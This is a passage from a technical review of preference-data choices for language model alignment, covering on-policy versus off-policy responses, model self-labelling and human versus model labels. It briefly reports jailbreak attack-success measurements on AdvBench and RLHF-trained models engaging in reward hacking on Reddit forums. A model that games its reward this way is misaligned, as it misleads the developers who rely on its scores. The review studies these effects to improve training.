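Topic variety can't be essential for transfer, because some narrow datasets transferred well, including the votes from a mathematics forum, OpenAI's health conversations and Anthropic's advice on users' dilemmas. Models trained on these datasets learned a standard that also applied in the tests. For example, a factual error is a fault in both a proof and a travel tip, and an invented citation is dishonest in both medicine and law. Qwen and Llama learned little that was useful elsewhere from the code pairs that Djuhera and colleagues tested, perhaps because the faults that make one program worse than another, such as a missing feature or a syntax error, have no close counterpart in a science question.

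The evidence that variety helps is strongest where the existing data leave out a whole kind of situation, as the chat-only RLHF data did for Anthropic's reward-hacking models. Song and colleagues, by contrast, improved their results by a quarter of a point when they chose prompts with more varied wording. Counting phrases or task categories can't distinguish these cases, because neither count shows whether a new prompt requires anything the old ones didn't.

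Song, He, Djuhera, Wang and their colleagues compared datasets, but none of them varied the range of topics while keeping size and quality fixed and then tested the model on a domain left out of training. Until someone does this with preference pairs, a developer with a limited budget has better reason to improve the responses and add missing kinds of situations than to spread the same number of pairs across more topics.

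## Whether training on the model's own responses helps transfer

The responses in a preference dataset can come from the model being trained (on-policy) or from other models or people (off-policy). Most studies that compare the two use the same outside reward model to label both, so they can vary the source of the responses while keeping the labeling method fixed. Many of these studies sample the model's own responses only once, before training, and still call them on-policy, although the model's outputs change as it learns.

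### What a pair teaches besides the right answer

Take two invented pairs for the question of whether Sydney is the capital of Australia.

| Pair | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | "Great question! The capital is actually **Canberra**." | "yes it is" |
| On-policy | "No. The capital of Australia is Canberra." | "Yes. Sydney is the capital of Australia." |

Two other models wrote the off-policy pair, and their responses differ in tone, length and formatting as well as in the answer. DPO can lower its loss on this pair by making greetings and bold type more likely, without teaching the model anything about Australia. Making "yes it is" less likely also achieves little if the model would never have written it. In the on-policy pair, the model wrote both responses in its usual style, so they differ almost only in the answer, and the rejected response is a mistake the model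 makes.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that shows how strong the effect of style can be. Suppose that the preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones come independently from $\pi_l$. The DPO loss is then lowest when

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

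Suppose also that a certain answer with a greeting is twice as common among preferred responses as among rejected ones, while the same answer without a greeting is equally common in both. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the greeting by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. Training that stops short of the optimum still raises those odds.

If one model writes both responses, the ratio no longer reflects differences between authors, but it still reflects the labeller's preferences. If a reward model gives higher scores to responses with greetings, a language model trained on its own responses will still learn to add greetings.

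### Safety data from one model or several

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of making preference pairs. They first ran SFT on each of six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a mixture of general and safety examples. They then ran DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, for general ability, and PKU-SafeRLHF, for safety.

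To test safety, they gave each model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. GPT-4o rated how harmful each response was from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the first column of figures averaged over all six models.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Six models | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
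| People's choice in the original dataset | the model's own | 56.5 | 64 | 68 |
| A larger open model's | the model's own | 54.8 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o's | the model's own | 53.8 | 56 | 66 |
| Best from six small models | worst from the same six | 28.3 | 26 | 40 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | original human-labelled pairs | 25.7 | 27 | 41 |
| Best from eleven models | worst from the same eleven | 22.2 | 30 | 39 |
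| Best of the model's own | worst of the model's own | 14.3 | 16 | 29 |

Each of the six models had the lowest attack rate when trained on its own responses. The pattern was the same with prompts from Anthropic's early assistant data.

In the first three rows, the outside response is always labelled as better, whatever it says, so these rows don't cleanly test who should write the responses. He and colleagues had already found that tying each label to one author damages DPO. Comparing the model's own responses with the two pools is fairer, because a reward model chose the best and worst response in all three cases. The advantage of using the model's own responses is smaller in this comparison. For three of the six models, the attack rate was only two or three points lower than with the eleven-model pool, which is within the noise of a 100-prompt test.

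The advantage of the model's own responses over the eleven-model pool also depends on how attack success is measured. When Wang and colleagues checked for stock refusal phrases, the pool did better, with an average attack success rate of 36% against 54% for the model's own responses. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, because a model can decline without using a stock phrase, as one trained model did when it replied that the instruction was "not appropriate for this platform".

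The choice of data hardly affected general ability. For each model, the average scores on five tests of knowledge and common sense were within about two points of one another. Scores on individual tests sometimes differed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 0.39 on TruthfulQA after training on its own responses and 0.50 after training with GPT-4o's responses as the preferred ones, but training on its own responses gave the higher score on a test of broad knowledge.

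Wang and colleagues explain the safety results by how easy it is to tell preferred from rejected responses. When one response in each pair came from GPT-4o and the other from the model itself, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier separated preferred from rejected responses nearly perfectly. When both came from the model, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores overlapped. Across all models and datasets, attack rates were lowest when the responses were moderately easy to separate. The model can rely on style when the responses are too easy to separate, while pairs that are too hard to separate may contain little information about safety.

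This is plausible, but nobody has identified the cue the models relied on. In one set-up with an attack rate of 51%, matching the length of the two sides lowered the rate only to 49%. Removing formatting marks raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs equally relevant to the prompt raised it to 53%.

Pairing a strong response with the model's own response can also work. Pan and colleagues did this, but generated new rejected responses from the current model throughout training. They prove that such training is nearly the same as SFT on the preferred responses, and the two gave similar win rates on AlpacaEval, 37.6% and 35.8%. Refreshing the rejected responses may prevent the shortcut of telling responses apart by style, because once the model has adopted the stronger model's style, its rejected responses have that style too. They didn't run a jailbreak test, so it is only a guess that this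 would help with safety.

*More is Less* tests only a small shift in domain. AdvBench is separate from the training data, but in both, the right response to a harmful request is to refuse. The general tests differ more from their training data, but their scores barely changed. The study is therefore good evidence that training on a model's own responses helps it refuse new harmful requests more reliably, but it provides almost no evidence about transfer to a different kind of task.

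### Scoring responses that nobody has labelled

Another possible advantage of on-policy training is that it can use unlabelled data, both new responses to the labelled prompts and responses to new prompts. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) calls this out-of-preference data. GRPO, which had a small gap between Reddit and news, trains on such responses.

Their analysis splits a policy's shortfall from the best possible policy into separate errors. With no KL penalty, and with $J$ standing for the average true reward, they show that

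$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_{\text{fixed}}) \le 2\epsilon_r + 2\epsilon_s + 2\epsilon_a, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_{\text{own}}) \le 2\epsilon_r + 2\epsilon_s$$

Here $\hat\pi_{\text{fixed}}$ is the policy trained on the responses in the dataset, and $\hat\pi_{\text{own}}$ is the policy trained on its own responses. $\epsilon_r$ is the reward model's largest error on any prompt and response, $\epsilon_s$ comes from having only a limited sample of prompts, and $\epsilon_a$ comes from having only a few responses to each prompt. Training on the policy's own responses removes $\epsilon_a$, and adding unlabelled prompts shrinks $\epsilon_s$, but neither reduces $\epsilon_r$.

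Li and colleagues tested this on small artificial problems in which the prompt is one or more numbers and the response is one of a few possible actions. The table shows the shortfall in true reward, so lower values are better.

| Problem | Labelled pairs | DPO | Own responses to labelled prompts | Own responses to ten times as many new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, policy and reward model use the same features | 20 | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
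| Linear, they use different features | 20 | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Small neural networks | 50 | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

New responses helped in every case, but new prompts clearly helped only with the neural networks, where twice as many prompts as labelled pairs was enough to reduce the shortfall to 0.197. In the linear problem with different features, DPO matched the best policy well near the labelled prompts but less well further away, where the other methods tended to do better.

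The experiments differ greatly from language model training. They had only four or ten possible actions, so the researchers could calculate the average reward over all of them exactly, whereas a language model can sample only a tiny share of its possible responses. The new prompts also came from the same range as the labelled ones. The results show that a reward model can help a policy on prompts that fall between its labelled examples, but not whether it helps in a new domain.

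*CroCo* applies the same idea to real models and across languages. It used 20,000 English prompts and their translations into six other European languages. Two models each wrote 64 responses to every prompt in each language. The reward model was trained on preference data only in English, although its base model was multilingual. The preferred response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was the one closest to two standard deviations below the average score. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) had compared 21 ways of building pairs and found that this choice of rejected response worked well.

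The study then tested the larger model, EuroLLM-9B, in three languages that were not in the new training data. The table shows its scores before training and the change after each method.

| | Norwegian | Portuguese | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 54.3 | 47.4 | 52.8 |
| SFT on translated responses from an existing dataset | −5.7 | −8.2 | −5.2 |
| SFT on the model's own best responses | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
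| DPO on pairs of the model's own responses | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

This is the most direct evidence on transfer in these studies. It suggests that training on a model's own responses mainly prevents a drop in performance, since switching to them in SFT removed nearly all of the drop, while DPO then added half a point or less. But the translated responses may have been worse in other ways, so authorship might not explain the whole difference.

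The gains were larger on open-ended requests. A Qwen judge preferred both models to their original versions in all 11 languages tested, including Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, which were absent from the training data. A second judge rated the smaller model less favourably and preferred its original version in Danish and English. *CroCo* also reports that off-policy responses reduced the benefit, and that generating new responses during training didn't increase it.

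### When the model rarely writes a good response

A model can't learn from its own good responses if it hardly ever produces any. If 1% of its responses to a prompt are good, a sample of five contains at least one good response about 5% of the time, and a sample of 64 about 47% of the time. When a sample contains none, the preferred response is just the least bad one. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise notes that what the model produces still limits preference training on fresh responses.

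*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources on five models, using the same UltraFeedback prompts and labelling every pair with PairRM, a small preference model. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates (%) after one round of DPO.

| Model | Before | Other models' responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
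| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Training on a model's own responses worked better only for Llama, which had already been through extensive post-training. The better source can change during training, as it did for Zephyr, a lightly trained version of Mistral 7B. After a first round on other models' responses, a second round on its own responses raised Zephyr's score to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for another round on other models' responses. Two rounds on its own responses brought the score to only 19.2%.

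Sun and colleagues infer that alignment has two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what people like and later needs high-quality ones. To test this, they also trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. In the first round, the Llama responses raised the win rate by 5.4 points and the UltraFeedback responses raised it by 12.7. In the second round, the Llama responses did better, with a gain of 8.6 points compared with 3.0. These results fit the theory, but a comparison of only two datasets can't show whether variety or some other difference between them was responsible.

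Their practical test uses the preference model to compare the model's own responses with the existing ones, and picks whichever source wins more often. This identified the better source in most cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, where the test favoured another such round although the existing responses worked better. A developer could run the test on prompts from the target domain, because a model that writes good chat responses may still write poor legal ones. The result would be only as reliable as the preference model is in that domain.

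*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same dependence on the starting model. A lightly trained Mistral model similar to Zephyr improved more when trained on responses from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B than on its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, which had been through more post-training, did better with their own responses, even though Qwen's scored higher. Kirk and colleagues' SFT model wrote too few good summaries of news articles for best-of-16 sampling to find, which suggests that a capable model can also, like Zephyr, produce too few good responses to learn from when it moves to a new domain.

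Training a model on its own responses can fail even when the model is capable. Sun and colleagues trained Llama first on other models' responses and then on its own, using SLiC-HF, an older preference method, instead of DPO. Llama's win rate fell to 12.7%, about half of what it was before any preference training.

### Letting the model write prompts and improve its drafts

If the model's first drafts are poor, a developer can try to improve them before using them as preferred responses. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, SynPO, that does this and also has the model write its own prompts.

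SynPO starts with 18,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo's answers to them. One copy of the model is trained to write prompts from keywords. It gets two keywords from a real prompt and one unrelated keyword, and has to reproduce the prompt, which teaches it to ignore words that don't fit. After training, it writes each new prompt from three keywords taken from a paragraph of web text. SynPO generates 50,000 prompts this way in each round.

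A second copy of the model learns to turn the current model's drafts into GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the same prompts, then rewrites the current model's drafts for the new prompts. Each rewritten draft becomes the preferred response in a pair, and the rejected response comes from the original model, before any preference training. A scoring model discards pairs in which the two responses are too close in quality. The original model then trains on the remaining pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, and the cycle repeats.

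The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval in per cent.

| Training after the initial SFT | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Own responses, best against worst of five, four rounds | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| UltraFeedback's preference pairs | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| SynPO, four rounds | 34.0 | 32.1 |

Plain sampling from the model's own responses did badly here, as expected from the results for Zephyr, which is the Mistral model in this table. SynPO did much better, but the term "self-boosting" overstates its independence, because the model learned to improve its drafts from GPT-4 Turbo. SFT on the 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers alone achieved more than half of SynPO's total gain, raising Llama to 20.1%. The new prompts made little difference. In a one-round comparison with 20,000 prompts from each source, the win rate was 24.3% with SynPO's prompts and 23.8% with UltraFeedback's.

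The evidence for wider transfer is also weaker than it first appears. Four rounds of SynPO raised the average on six general benchmarks by 3.2 points for Mistral and 5.0 for Llama. TruthfulQA contributed 2.6 and 3.1 of those points, respectively, and the starting prompts came from UltraFeedback, which includes TruthfulQA questions. On school mathematics, Llama improved from 51.9 to 55.7, but Mistral fell from 34.7 to 31.1. Dong and colleagues attribute the fall to Mistral's smaller scoring model, which was worse at filtering out wrong answers.

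SynPO's preferred and rejected responses always come from different versions of the model, which *More is Less* warns about. The general benchmarks might not reveal any harm, since *More is Less* found damage to safety but almost none to general ability. Nobody has yet tested a SynPO model on jailbreaks.

### Mixing the two sources

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, used DPO to train two Llama-based models on pairs of their own responses or on the same number of pairs of other models' responses, all labelled by one reward model. Overall, the two sources worked about equally well. On UltraFeedback prompts, the model that had been through only SFT before DPO reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 14.2% with other models' responses, 15.2% with its own and 20.6% with an equal mixture. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 27.9%, 27.3% and 29.4%.

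Which source of responses worked better depended on the task. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own responses rather than other models' gave win rates 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi suggest that a model's own responses help most where answers are right or wrong, and that other models' responses add variety where many different answers could be good. This explanation is reasonable, but AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts in all, so differences of three points within a category could be due to chance.

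A small share of the model's own responses may be enough. When Pan and colleagues made them 10% of a dataset with good preferred responses, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share did no better. With weaker preferred responses, the gain was only about two points. *WPO* (2024), which gives more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to write, also got its best results from mixing the model's own responses with others. The model's own responses were more useful there as rejected examples than as preferred ones, which makes sense if their main value is to show the model its own mistakes.

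*InCo-DPO* mixes the sources within a single response by having a stronger model write the first two to eight tokens and the model being trained write the rest. Even this short opening raised the reward model's scores, while the text stayed close to what the model would normally write. The resulting preference pairs worked better than those from either source alone.

None of these mixing studies held out a domain for testing. They chose or tested their mixtures mainly on general chat, so the best proportions for fiction, say, could be quite different from those for code.

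## Whether a model's own labels can replace human ones

Each pair of responses needs a label for which one is better, regardless of who or what wrote them. Most studies of on-policy training get these labels from an outside reward model. The model being trained can also label the pairs itself, which is far cheaper than paying people, but it may only repeat preferences it already has.

### Two ways for a model to label

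One way to get preference labels from a model is to ask it which of two responses is better. The standard judging prompt that Lambert reproduces lists qualities to consider, such as accuracy and depth, and instructs the judge to ignore the length of the responses, their order and the names of the assistants. All three tend to bias model judges, and the instruction doesn't always prevent this.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, measure how strongly the model prefers one response to another, as well as which one it prefers. They take the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next word and rescale them to sum to one. If the model gives A 52% and B 28%, it prefers A with probability 0.65. They also ask the model again with the responses in the opposite order.

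Small models need training before their preference labels match human ones more often than guessing would. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, matched the human label on 45% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 52% of pairs of Reddit summaries. After training on the human labels in each dataset, it matched 70% and 71%.

The second way is to use the implicit reward of a model that has been through DPO, which is $\beta$ times the change in a response's log-probability since the reference model. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that the log-probability has risen by 5 for the first response and fallen by 1 for the second. Their scores are 0.5 and −0.1, so the probability that the first is better is

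$$\sigma\big(0.5-(-0.1)\big)=\sigma(0.6)\approx 0.65$$

and the model labels the first response as preferred.

The score uses the change in probability because a bland response can be very likely without being good. It also adds up the changes over every token, which can favour long responses. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.05 on average, a 200-token response scores twice as high as a 100-token one.

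### Spreading a small set of labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, used implicit rewards to supplement a small set of labelled pairs, a method they call SPA (SELFEE in an earlier version). They first trained a Mistral 7B SFT model with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback. The model then wrote two responses to each of 8,000 new prompts, labelled the pairs by implicit reward and trained on them. Two more rounds used 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts.

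Some of these labels are bound to be wrong, so SPA trains less firmly on the 10% of pairs the model is least certain about. This added about one point to the final score.

The table shows AlpacaEval win rates in per cent. PairRM is the small outside preference model that Sun and colleagues used.

| Training after SFT | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58 | 4.72 |
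| DPO on the 2,000 labelled pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 |
| Three rounds, labels from asking the model | 9.28 | 9.18 |
| Three rounds, labels from PairRM | 11.87 | 9.46 |
| Three rounds of SPA | 15.39 | 21.13 |
| DPO on all of UltraFeedback (Zephyr) | 11.75 | 10.03 |

SPA beat Zephyr with a thirtieth of the labels, but this doesn't show that its labels are better than the originals, because Zephyr trained on other models' responses and SPA trained mostly on its own. The comparison with PairRM is fairer because Kim and colleagues started both methods from the same model after the first round. One more round reached 15.08% with implicit-reward labels and 13.57% with PairRM's. They suggest that PairRM falls behind because it stays fixed as the responses move away from what it was trained on, while the implicit reward changes along with the model.

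Kim and colleagues describe the 2,000 labels as human, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and AlpacaEval's judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The experiment therefore shows that a model can extend GPT-4's preferences to new data well enough to score well with a closely related judge, but it provides little evidence about human preferences.

Some of the gain also reflects longer answers, since the ordinary win rate increased much more than the length-controlled one. Between the second and third rounds, the ordinary rate rose from 19.94% to 21.13% while the length-controlled rate fell from 16.23% to 15.39%.

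SPA still benefited from outside labels. After two rounds, it reached 10.36% when it started with 0.8% of UltraFeedback's labels and 18.52% when it started with 10%. With no labelled pairs, an instruction-tuned Mistral model improved only from 10.14% to 11.59%.

### Replaying the original labels

A model that learns only from its own labels may keep reinforcing its existing judgments and lose what it learned from the original labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, try to prevent this with a method called DICE, which starts from a model already trained with DPO. In each round, the model writes 16 responses to every prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a pair. The model then trains on an equal mix of these new pairs and data from the original dataset.

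DICE also corrects for length. Without this correction, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty for each character, and they set its size to make preferred and rejected responses about equally long. This reduced the average difference to 21 characters.

Two rounds of DICE raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate from 12.69% to 20.71% and that of a Llama-3 8B model from 18.20% to 27.55%. When the models instead labelled pairs by answering a judging prompt, their win rates reached only 14.14% and 21.80%. More DPO on the original pairs alone lowered Zephyr's win rate to 4.96%.

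The replay seems to have contributed little to this, at least at first. The table shows Zephyr's win rate after one round.

| | Own labels only | Half replayed |
|---|---|---|
| No length correction | 13.32 | 15.92 |
| Length correction | 18.88 | 19.03 |

Once the length correction was in place, replay added 0.15 points. Over two rounds, a half share of replayed data still worked best of the five shares tested, so replay may matter more as training goes on. Even with replay, Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. They describe the replayed pairs as human preference data, but these too came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, so the experiment doesn't show whether human labels limit drift better than GPT-4's.

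### How far to trust the implicit reward

Chen and colleagues also checked 500 of DICE's pairs against GPT-4o's judgments. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them, while a separate reward model trained on the same data from the same base model agreed on 62.4%. This comparison probably favors the implicit reward, because DICE built its pairs from the responses that this reward scored furthest apart.

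Other comparisons favour separate reward models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, report that implicit reward models tend to generalise worse, especially outside the training distribution, even when both kinds of model share their data, loss function and base model. The problem appears under shifts in the tokens themselves, which is plausible because an implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular words, so a good answer in unfamiliar wording could easily score low. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had also compared the two kinds and found that the implicit reward generalised less well.

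These findings may be compatible. DICE applied its reward to responses the model had just written to prompts from a familiar dataset. Chen and colleagues also accept that separate reward models do better across a wider range of tasks when data are plentiful. A developer who wants labels for a new domain is less well placed, because the domain's vocabulary may be new too.

Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025), in *SeRA*, use the implicit reward more cautiously. They keep only the pairs with the largest margins (the difference between the two changes in log-probability, 6 in the example above). When they picked pairs from UltraFeedback this way, the trained TinyLlama's rewards followed response length less closely than with three alternatives, including selection by GPT-4's scores. DICE had found a strong preference for length in the same kind of reward. The results probably differ because the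 pairs in this test already had outside labels, so the reward was used only to choose pairs, not to decide which response won.

### The claim to generalise better than RLHF

None of these methods was tested on a domain held out of training. Zhai and colleagues did test their online self-preferring (OSP) models this way, and claim that they are more robust than RLHF models on out-of-domain tasks.

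In OSP, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and its SFT version judges them by answering a comparison prompt. Training then aims to match the strength of the judge's preference. If the judge prefers a response with probability 0.65, the target for the probability implied by the model's implicit rewards is also 0.65, whereas DPO would keep pushing that probability towards 1.

For the out-of-domain test, the researchers trained both the judge and a reward model for RLHF on Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then used each to align TinyLlama on questions from two Reddit forums, one about baking and one about academic life. With the full helpfulness dataset, RLHF led to serious reward hacking on both forums, but OSP did not.

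The size of the advantage is unclear because the paper plots the scores without giving the numbers. This test also compared the method only with RLHF, while DPO and one of its variants appear only in the in-domain comparisons.

OSP may also have won for reasons other than generalisation. Its judge was more accurate than the reward model even on the original data (70% against 62%), and the two methods used different losses. Oddly, both methods did better on the forums when their labellers had seen only 2% of the helpfulness data. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the weaker reward model couldn't push the policy hard enough to cause much hacking. If so, weak training explains part of the apparent generalisation in that case.

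The result is encouraging for model judges, though it comes from two forums and a very small model. It doesn't show that they make human labels unnecessary, because the judge had learned its preferences from human comparisons.

### A small labeller on four forums

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, compare a model's labels with human ones more directly. Their labeller is a separate model, much smaller than the one it helps to train. They train it as an ordinary reward model on 30% of a dataset's human labels, and it then labels the other 70%. The larger model trains on those pairs with DPO, and each pair counts in proportion to the labeller's confidence:

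$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1$$

Here $s_w$ is the labeller's score for the response it prefers, and $s_l$ is its score for the other response. The pair's weight is 0 if the scores are equal, 0.46 if they differ by one point, and 0.91 if they differ by three.

One of their tests used four Reddit forums from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where the human labels come from readers' votes. Qwen2.5-0.5B labelled the data for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's responses that a scoring model rated above the SFT model's, so 50 means no improvement.

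| Forum | 7B, human labels | 7B, weighted model labels | 14B, human labels | 14B, weighted model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 53.6 | 56.4 | 50.6 | 55.1 |
| Baking | 49.1 | 51.4 | 56.6 | 58.4 |
| Engineering | 56.9 | 59.1 | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| Philosophy | 58.1 | 60.0 | 51.0 | 56.8 |

The averages are 53.9 with human labels and 56.6 with the small model's. Without the confidence weights, the average with the small model's labels was still 55.8, so most of the advantage came from the labels themselves. These are single training runs and the differences are modest, but all eight favor the small model's labels.

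The comparison is well designed in one important respect, because the prompts and responses stay the same while the labels change. Before DPO, however, each model went through SFT on the responses its labeller preferred, so the two columns may not measure improvement over the same SFT model.

A bigger problem is that the scorer belongs to the SteamSHP family, which was trained on the same Stanford dataset, so it and the labeller had both learned to predict readers' votes. Some votes are noise, and a labeller that discounts them should give cleaner training data. Anthropic's data, which Afzali and colleagues also used, contain a pair in which both responses are "You're welcome." Ordinary DPO counts that pair like any other, while the small model gave it a weight of about 0.03. But a philosopher may vote for an answer because of a subtle point that a small model can't detect. The labeller would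 discount that vote too, and the scorer might not penalise the trained model for missing the point.

GPT-4's judgments provide some independent support, though they don't cover the forums. On three other datasets, GPT-4 preferred the 14-billion-parameter model's responses to the SFT baseline's 83.1% of the time after training on the weighted labels and 77.8% after training on the original ones. GPT-4 had itself produced a third of the "human" labels in that comparison, because one of the datasets was UltraFeedback.

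A developer who already has a good number of human labels in a domain can probably let a small model label the rest without an obvious loss there. The study doesn't support dropping the human-labeled first 30%. Nor does it show that the advantage would carry over to another domain, because it tested each model only on the forum it was trained on.

The same paper contains evidence that the labeller's skill is narrow. When Afzali and colleagues had it label fresh responses from a 3-billion-parameter policy during training, the policy beat its SFT baseline on 55.1% of Anthropic's prompts. With an off-the-shelf reward model about the same size as the labeller, the figure was 85.3%. The prompts still came from the same dataset, and the researchers attribute the labeller's weaker result to the change in the responses.

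An imbalance in the labeller's training data also carries over to the larger model. When 20% of the labeller's examples were about harmlessness instead of half, the larger model's harmlessness score fell from 60.5 to 56.1, even though the pairs the larger model trained on were still evenly split.

### Agreement and shared error

Models agree with one another more than people do, but this may not make them better labellers. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three doctoral students and six language models to label the same 300 pairs of Chinese responses.

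| Labellers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two students | 77–80% |
| A student and a model | 74–90% |
| Two models | 90–96% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. The students and models did agree often, and one student agreed with every model more often than with either of the other students. But three students from similar backgrounds are a narrow sample. The students could also declare a tie, which the models' averaged scores would rarely produce, and this may have lowered the students' agreement with one another.

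High agreement among models isn't evidence of accuracy. Suppose three labellers are each wrong about 20% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, any two agree on 68% of pairs, and a majority vote is wrong on only about 10%. If all three make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, but the majority vote is still wrong on 20%.

Language models are likely to make the same mistakes because they learn from overlapping text, and many learn from one another's output. In Jin and colleagues' study, they also followed the same instructions, which told them to score each response for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. Zhai and colleagues noticed that their judge favoured longer responses, and that their models' answers grew longer as a result. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but the trained model can't distinguish a consistent bias towards length from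 a real preference.

Model judges can also be right for the wrong reasons, as Lai and colleagues found with reward models. In one of Zhai and colleagues' examples, one of two replies to a question about a Mongolian dish was about growing patchouli. GPT-4 rightly rejected that reply, but wrote in its explanation that both replies had confirmed what the dish was.

People share errors too. Chen and colleagues think the bias towards longer responses in preference training probably began with human annotators. Mixing human and model labels helps only to the extent that people and models make different errors.

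### The case for human labels

HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang et al.) argues that a dataset labelled by a model can't be much better than the model's judgement. Its example is GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback and gets 86.0% of pairs right on RewardBench, well behind the best reward models trained on good human labels. GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it.

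The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The same paper rejects RewardBench as a test of current reward models, partly because GPT-4 helped decide some of the benchmark's correct answers. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

The cap isn't strict, either. Afzali and colleagues' small labellers agreed with human labels on only about 63% of Anthropic's pairs, but models trained on their labels often scored higher than models trained on the human labels. A student can do better than its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are scattered. It is much less likely to avoid a mistake that the teacher makes every time, so the argument still holds for those mistakes.

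A better reason for human labels is that people can bring in information the model lacks. Wang and colleagues encouraged their annotators to check claims on the internet and barred them from using language models. An engineer who runs a program and sees it fail learns something that an implicit reward can't supply, because that reward reflects only what the model learned in training. A model judge with search or a code interpreter could get some of this information too.

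How much human specialists add is still uncertain. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how a model acting as a specialist compares with a real specialist. They noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, despite having the strongest models. The hiring shows that the companies thought the labels were worth paying for, but not how much the labels improved their models.

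Model labels are sometimes better than human ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's labels were better than low-quality human labels, such as those from early datasets with little quality control.

### The missing experiment

A test of whether human labels carry over to new domains better than a model's would need to keep the prompts and responses the same, change only the labeller, and evaluate the trained models on a domain that neither set of labels covered. Ideally, people would judge the results. Experiments like this are very rare, and none of the studies described here is one. Afzali and colleagues changed the labels on fixed pairs but tested in the same domain. Zhai and colleagues tested on new forums but compared two ways of using human labels. Karouzos and colleagues tested on new domains, but their teacher replaced the preferred responses as well as the labels.

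Afzali and colleagues have already trained models on four forums with both human and model-generated labels. Testing each model on the other three forums would give twelve transfer results for each model size without further training.
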